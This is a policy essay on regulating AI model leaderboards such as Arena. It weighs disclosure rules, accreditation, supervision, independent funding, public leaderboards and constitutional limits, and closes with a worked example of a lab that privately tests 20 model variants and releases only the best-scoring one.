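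Recent American experience isn't encouraging for publicly run leaderboards. The director of the government's testing center, Chris Fall, left after three months, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a University of Oxford memo, that governments tend to be cautious with public money and slow to build skills in new fields. They also warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding.

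A simulation by Dave and colleagues gives public bodies a reason not to order every operator to keep its questions secret, even though such a rule looks sensible. They modelled a market with six labs, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, and compared each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs that benchmark matched best. Keeping the questions and their weights secret narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. Dave and colleagues set many of the simulation's rules by hand and treat its results as hypotheses.

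These objections apply more to running a leaderboard than to supervising one. An inspector wouldn't need to know how to design a benchmark to check whether Arena's published count of private variants matched its records. NIST's long-running tests of face recognition software show that a public body can produce a good ranking when the answers are clearly right or wrong.

### Would the benefits exceed the costs?

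Nobody has measured the benefits. Suppose 10,000 organisations each spend $100,000 a year on AI models, or $1 billion in total, and better rankings increase the value they get by 0.1%. That gain is worth $1 million a year, enough to pay a few people to enforce a disclosure rule but not enough to fund an arena like ARIA's, which costs about £10 million over three years. If the improvement were 1%, either would be worthwhile.

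An opponent could fairly reply that both percentages are guesses, and that the sum leaves out legal disputes and operators who give up. But the measures differ so much in cost that this premise can be true of only some of them.

### What current laws and bills cover

Kalkar and colleagues list five American state laws and three proposals, up to October 2026, on AI audits or independent verification organisations (bodies that would assess AI systems against safety criteria). None of the eight regulates leaderboards.

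California's laws come closest to regulating leaderboards. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency must write criteria by 2028 for designating verification organisations. Senator McNerney's office describes the scheme as voluntary. A companion law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered people from selling a "covered AI audit" from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Arena's rankings don't check those controls, so Arena could almost certainly continue without registering.

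Both laws are fairly tolerant of conflicts of interest. Under SB 813, a company may pay its own assessor at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. An early draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final version only bars them from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job there during the audit, though this would still cover the kind of job talks Bak-Coleman complained about.

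Several bills in Congress would regulate labs:

| Bill | What it would do | Possible effect on leaderboards |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require large labs to undergo an independent assessment every six months | None |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Require labs to submit their most powerful models for government testing before release | None |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Require labs to disclose how they evaluate their models | Could reveal private testing |
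| Future of AI Innovation Act | Have the government's testing center develop voluntary standards and benchmarks | Could lead to public alternatives |

The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Representative Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It went to committee in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The risk evaluation bill would put the tests in the Department of Energy (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The innovation bill dates from February 2026 (summarised in Settra, *The Framework Newsletter 3.06.2026*, 2026).

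The transparency bill, introduced in March 2026, could affect leaderboards most. Alston Privacy says the bill is meant to inform the public without regulating AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write the disclosure rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The FTC might be able to make labs list the variants they had tested on Arena, but that duty would not apply to Arena itself.

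Ordinary consumer law already covers the worst conduct. In 2020 the FTC alleged that LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products, sold higher places in rankings it called objective. The company agreed to pay $350,000. An AI leaderboard that secretly sold places would risk similar action, but one that openly sells evaluations to the labs it ranks probably wouldn't.

### Leaving leaderboards alone, or certifying them

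The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that benchmarking should be "free of direct government or business sector control", drawing on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who saw voluntary associations as the foundation of American democracy. This is an awkward defence of Arena, a business with venture investors. Adding no new rules would avoid regulatory mistakes, but readers would still depend on critics, rivals and consumer law, and labs' rejected variants and operators' sources of revenue would stay hidden.

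A milder measure is to set voluntary standards and accredit operators that meet them. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies could review an evaluator's internal governance before accrediting it. Lawfare has published a proposal for an AI benchmarking consortium modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. The institute is funded by insurers, who have good reason to want accurate ratings because they pay for the crashes. The closest equivalents to these funders in AI would be insurers and large buyers.

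Accreditation would let careful operators prove their quality, but careless ones could choose not to apply. The safety standards that labs are discussing might not help either, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading labs, excludes general performance tests from its report on outside assessments. Leaderboards would need their own standard, and buyers would have to care whether an operator met it.

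### Disclosure, and supervision of the largest

Willison and Singh et al. want Arena to publish more about private testing, and a legislature could require it. In the mathematical model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a benchmark becomes more valid when its operator is open about methods, evaluators' credentials and checks for leaked questions, but less valid when the operator publishes the questions. A good law would therefore require operators to disclose how they run their leaderboards but not the questions in a secret test.

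For Arena, the disclosures could include the scores of private variants, the effect of each vote filter, the data each lab receives and the share of revenue from ranked labs. Disclosure wouldn't remove the conflicts of interest, though, or help someone who reads only a headline.

A further step would be to supervise only the most used leaderboards. None of the writers on AI evaluation discussed here proposes this, but the EU's revised rules for financial benchmarks follow the same principle. A law could cover, for example, leaderboards that public agencies use to choose suppliers, or those that most large labs cite when releasing a model. The supervisor could inspect confidential records, require notice of changes in method and hear appeals from labs.

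Unlike disclosure alone, supervision would have someone outside the company check whether the published figures were true. But small leaderboards would be exempt, and labs might advertise their scores from those instead. A supervisor also couldn't make voters better at spotting factual errors.

### Paying for independence

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in Tech Policy Press in July 2025. Labs would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into the fund, or about $10–50 million for each leading company. A nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay independent assessors. Assessors would have to move to a different lab after a set period so that they didn't grow too close to one.

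Koivula and Tlaie designed the fund for safety assessments, but it could also pay for leaderboards. If five labs contributed $30 million each, a tenth of the total would be $15 million a year, 50% more than the US testing center receives.

They would start with the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are labs, so a lab that disliked the results could stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory, as it is for the companies that fund America's audit regulator. Neither labs nor evaluators would govern their fund, and some of the money would pay for repeat tests that the labs and the original evaluator couldn't block. They contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

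A fund should also stop its evaluators from selling advice to the labs they test. Kalkar and colleagues recommend this, and a similar view came up at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). Under that rule, Arena couldn't qualify for funding without giving up much of its current business.

Thurnherr and colleagues' method for deciding who should develop a test also supports this kind of funding. They first ask who has the necessary skills, money and access, and then which of those candidates are quick and independent enough. A test that uses classified information about biological weapons should stay inside government. A ranking of chatbots needs no secret information, and outsiders can check much of the method, so grants to several independent groups would suit it better.

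Funding would reduce an operator's dependence on labs, but it wouldn't stop private testing on Arena. It also wouldn't guarantee an audience. Yupp closed despite raising $33 million, and even a reliable ranking won't change how labs behave if nobody quotes it.

### A public leaderboard

ARC Prize (2025), which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, asked the US government to establish a benchmarking hub and to support independent benchmark organisations. It is one itself, so it could benefit from that support. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) makes a broader case for public AI, arguing that regulation can restrain harmful behaviour but does little to ensure everyone has access to useful services.

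France already runs a public leaderboard, compar:IA, for people who use AI in French. By 7 February 2026 it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its data was in French, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Arena's text ranking had about 37 times as many votes by November, but most of its voters speak English, so their votes can't show a French school which model writes well in French. But public ownership doesn't solve the problems of voting. aivancity criticised compar:IA's ranking for measuring popularity more than accuracy, a complaint people also make about Arena.

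Wohnig and colleagues propose a test closer to a school exam, in which models would answer secret questions in a sealed computing environment. NIST or MLCommons could host it, with entry fees and public funding to cover the costs. Old questions would remain available for practice. The exam would supplement open benchmarks.

Such an exam would make it much harder to train on the answers. But in PeerBench, the prototype Wohnig and colleagues built, labs keep their models on their own servers and receive the questions over the internet. PeerBench still lacks the sealed environment, which is the hardest part to get labs to accept.

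*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) instead proposes that regulators provide places where the people affected by an AI tool can help evaluate it for a particular use and can challenge decisions about it. This would suit a city choosing a chatbot for its residents better than a national leaderboard would, but a separate process for every use would be slow and expensive.

### Slow rules and fast models

California's agency has almost 16 months after the signing of SB 813 to write its criteria. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro tripled in about half that time. A law that named a benchmark would become outdated as quickly as a standard that named one. Even the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold could miss a dangerous model if labs learned to train such models with less computing power.

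Rules about an operator's conduct go out of date more slowly. A rule requiring operators to publish the number of private variants would work as well for a model from 2030 as for one from 2023. Public bodies can also act quickly when they have the staff. The American and British institutes, for example, tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

Delay is a bigger problem for a public exam. Wohnig and colleagues acknowledge that the fairest method is to give all models the same unseen questions at the same time, but new models then have to wait for the next sitting. For their prototype, they chose to test each model on arrival, which is faster but means that models face different questions. If a public body chose the fairer method, Arena would still get the publicity on launch day.

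### Is a ranking a protected opinion?

American courts have often treated rankings as opinions, which the First Amendment protects. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit by Search King, a company Google had demoted in its page rankings, because the rankings were protected opinions. ZL Technologies, a software company, also lost when it sued the research firm Gartner over a low place in Gartner's "Magic Quadrant" chart of suppliers. A lab that sued Arena over its rank would probably fail too, and a law regulating how Arena ranks models would face a serious constitutional challenge.

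This protection has limits. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to extend it to credit ratings that the agencies had given only to a select group of investors. Arena's private evaluations for paying customers resemble those ratings more than its public table does. Also, a false statement about how many votes a model received is a claim of fact, not an opinion.

Disclosure rules are easier to defend, because the Supreme Court has allowed governments to require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising. The number of variants a lab tested seems to fit that description. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A law that required Arena to explain what it considers a good answer could fail for similar reasons.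 Attaching conditions to grants or public contracts would be safer, since an operator could turn the money down.

### Rules that help the largest operator

Complying with a complicated rule can cost a small organisation nearly as much as a large one. If compliance cost $1 million a year, Arena would spend about 1% of its annualised revenue as of June 2026, while a university group with a budget of $500,000 would have to close its leaderboard. The EU narrowed its rules on financial benchmarks partly because of this kind of burden.

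Exempting small operators solves that problem, but buyers might then take official supervision as a sign of quality and trust the largest operator even more. California anticipated this in SB 813, which requires the agency to state that publishing its criteria doesn't mean it endorses any AI system. Readers may miss such notices, just as many missed the wording in Meta's announcement about Maverick.

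Requiring leaderboards to hold a licence would tend to entrench Arena by protecting it from newcomers, but requiring Arena to release its votes would help newcomers, because a rival could study the data and publish a better ranking.

### Governments with a side

A government that runs a leaderboard may have an interest in who wins. The US testing center belongs to the Commerce Department, which imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in 2026. The center's director at the time, Fall, joined talks about restoring access to the models. If Anthropic had wanted to dispute a test result at that point, it would have had to do so with the department that had just restricted its models.

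Governments also own shares in chip and AI companies. The United States took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, has invested in Mistral, whose model came first on the French government's leaderboard. California would also have a conflict of interest if it supervised Arena, because the investment office of its public university co-led two of the company's funding rounds.

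National rivalry makes this worse, because a ranking that puts a country's own models first is useful propaganda. Several governments could run a leaderboard together, but the existing network of AI institutes doesn't include China, so Chinese labs might not trust a leaderboard run by that network.

Publishing the data, as compar:IA does, is a better safeguard than promising to be neutral. Kalkar and colleagues also point out that an oversight body doesn't have to be part of government. They cite ABET, an American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees, with published criteria and an appeals process. A supervisor that checks records has fewer chances to favour a national company than one that decides which model is best.

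### One lab, twenty variants

Suppose a lab privately tests 20 variants on Arena, with 1,000 votes each. It releases the best, which scores 1,500, and withdraws the other 19. A rival lab tests only one version, which scores 1,485 from many more votes. A buyer who sees only the two scores would choose the first lab's model.

Luck could account for the whole lead, since the best of 20 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. Knowing that the lab had tested 20 variants would give the buyer a reason for caution, but seeing the other 19 scores would be much more useful.

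After 1,000 votes, chance alone gives scores a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the 20 scores vary by only that much, the variants are probably equally good. The best estimate of the winner's true score is then the average of all 20, about 1,480, which makes the rival's model slightly better.

If the standard deviation is 23 points, the average is about 1,457, and roughly 77% of the variance comes from real differences between the variants. The winner is 43 points above average, and keeping 77% of that lead gives an estimate of 1,490. The buyer should then prefer the first model after all, but only if their tastes resemble the voters'.

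| Option | The lab | The operator | The buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | Keeps 19 scores hidden | Marks the new score "preliminary" under its own rules | Sees 1,500 and a warning |
| Voluntary standards with accreditation | Must disclose its variants only if the operator adopts such a standard | Can earn a mark of quality or ignore the scheme | Can choose an accredited leaderboard, if there is one |
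| Mandatory disclosure | Has all 20 scores published once its model is out | Publishes records it already has | Can estimate how much of the score is luck |
| Supervision of the most used | Faces checks on Arena but could test on a smaller site | Opens its records to inspectors | Can rely on someone else to check the figures |
| Funding for independent operators | Can still select on Arena, but also faces tests it doesn't pay for | Gains better-funded rivals | Gets a second opinion on the released model |
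| Public leaderboard | Enters the released model under a limit on entries, as in NIST's face recognition tests | Competes with a free public service | Gets a score with little selection, perhaps after the launch |

New votes soon remove most of the luck, as LMArena has said, and a 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes. For this buyer, the price of the two models may matter more than their order. But the lab gets its publicity on launch day, before the new votes come in.

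Disclosure might also lead the lab to do its testing elsewhere. It could pay its own raters to compare the 20 variants and enter only the winner on Arena. That would keep the lucky votes out of the public score, but buyers would know even less about how the lab had chosen its model.
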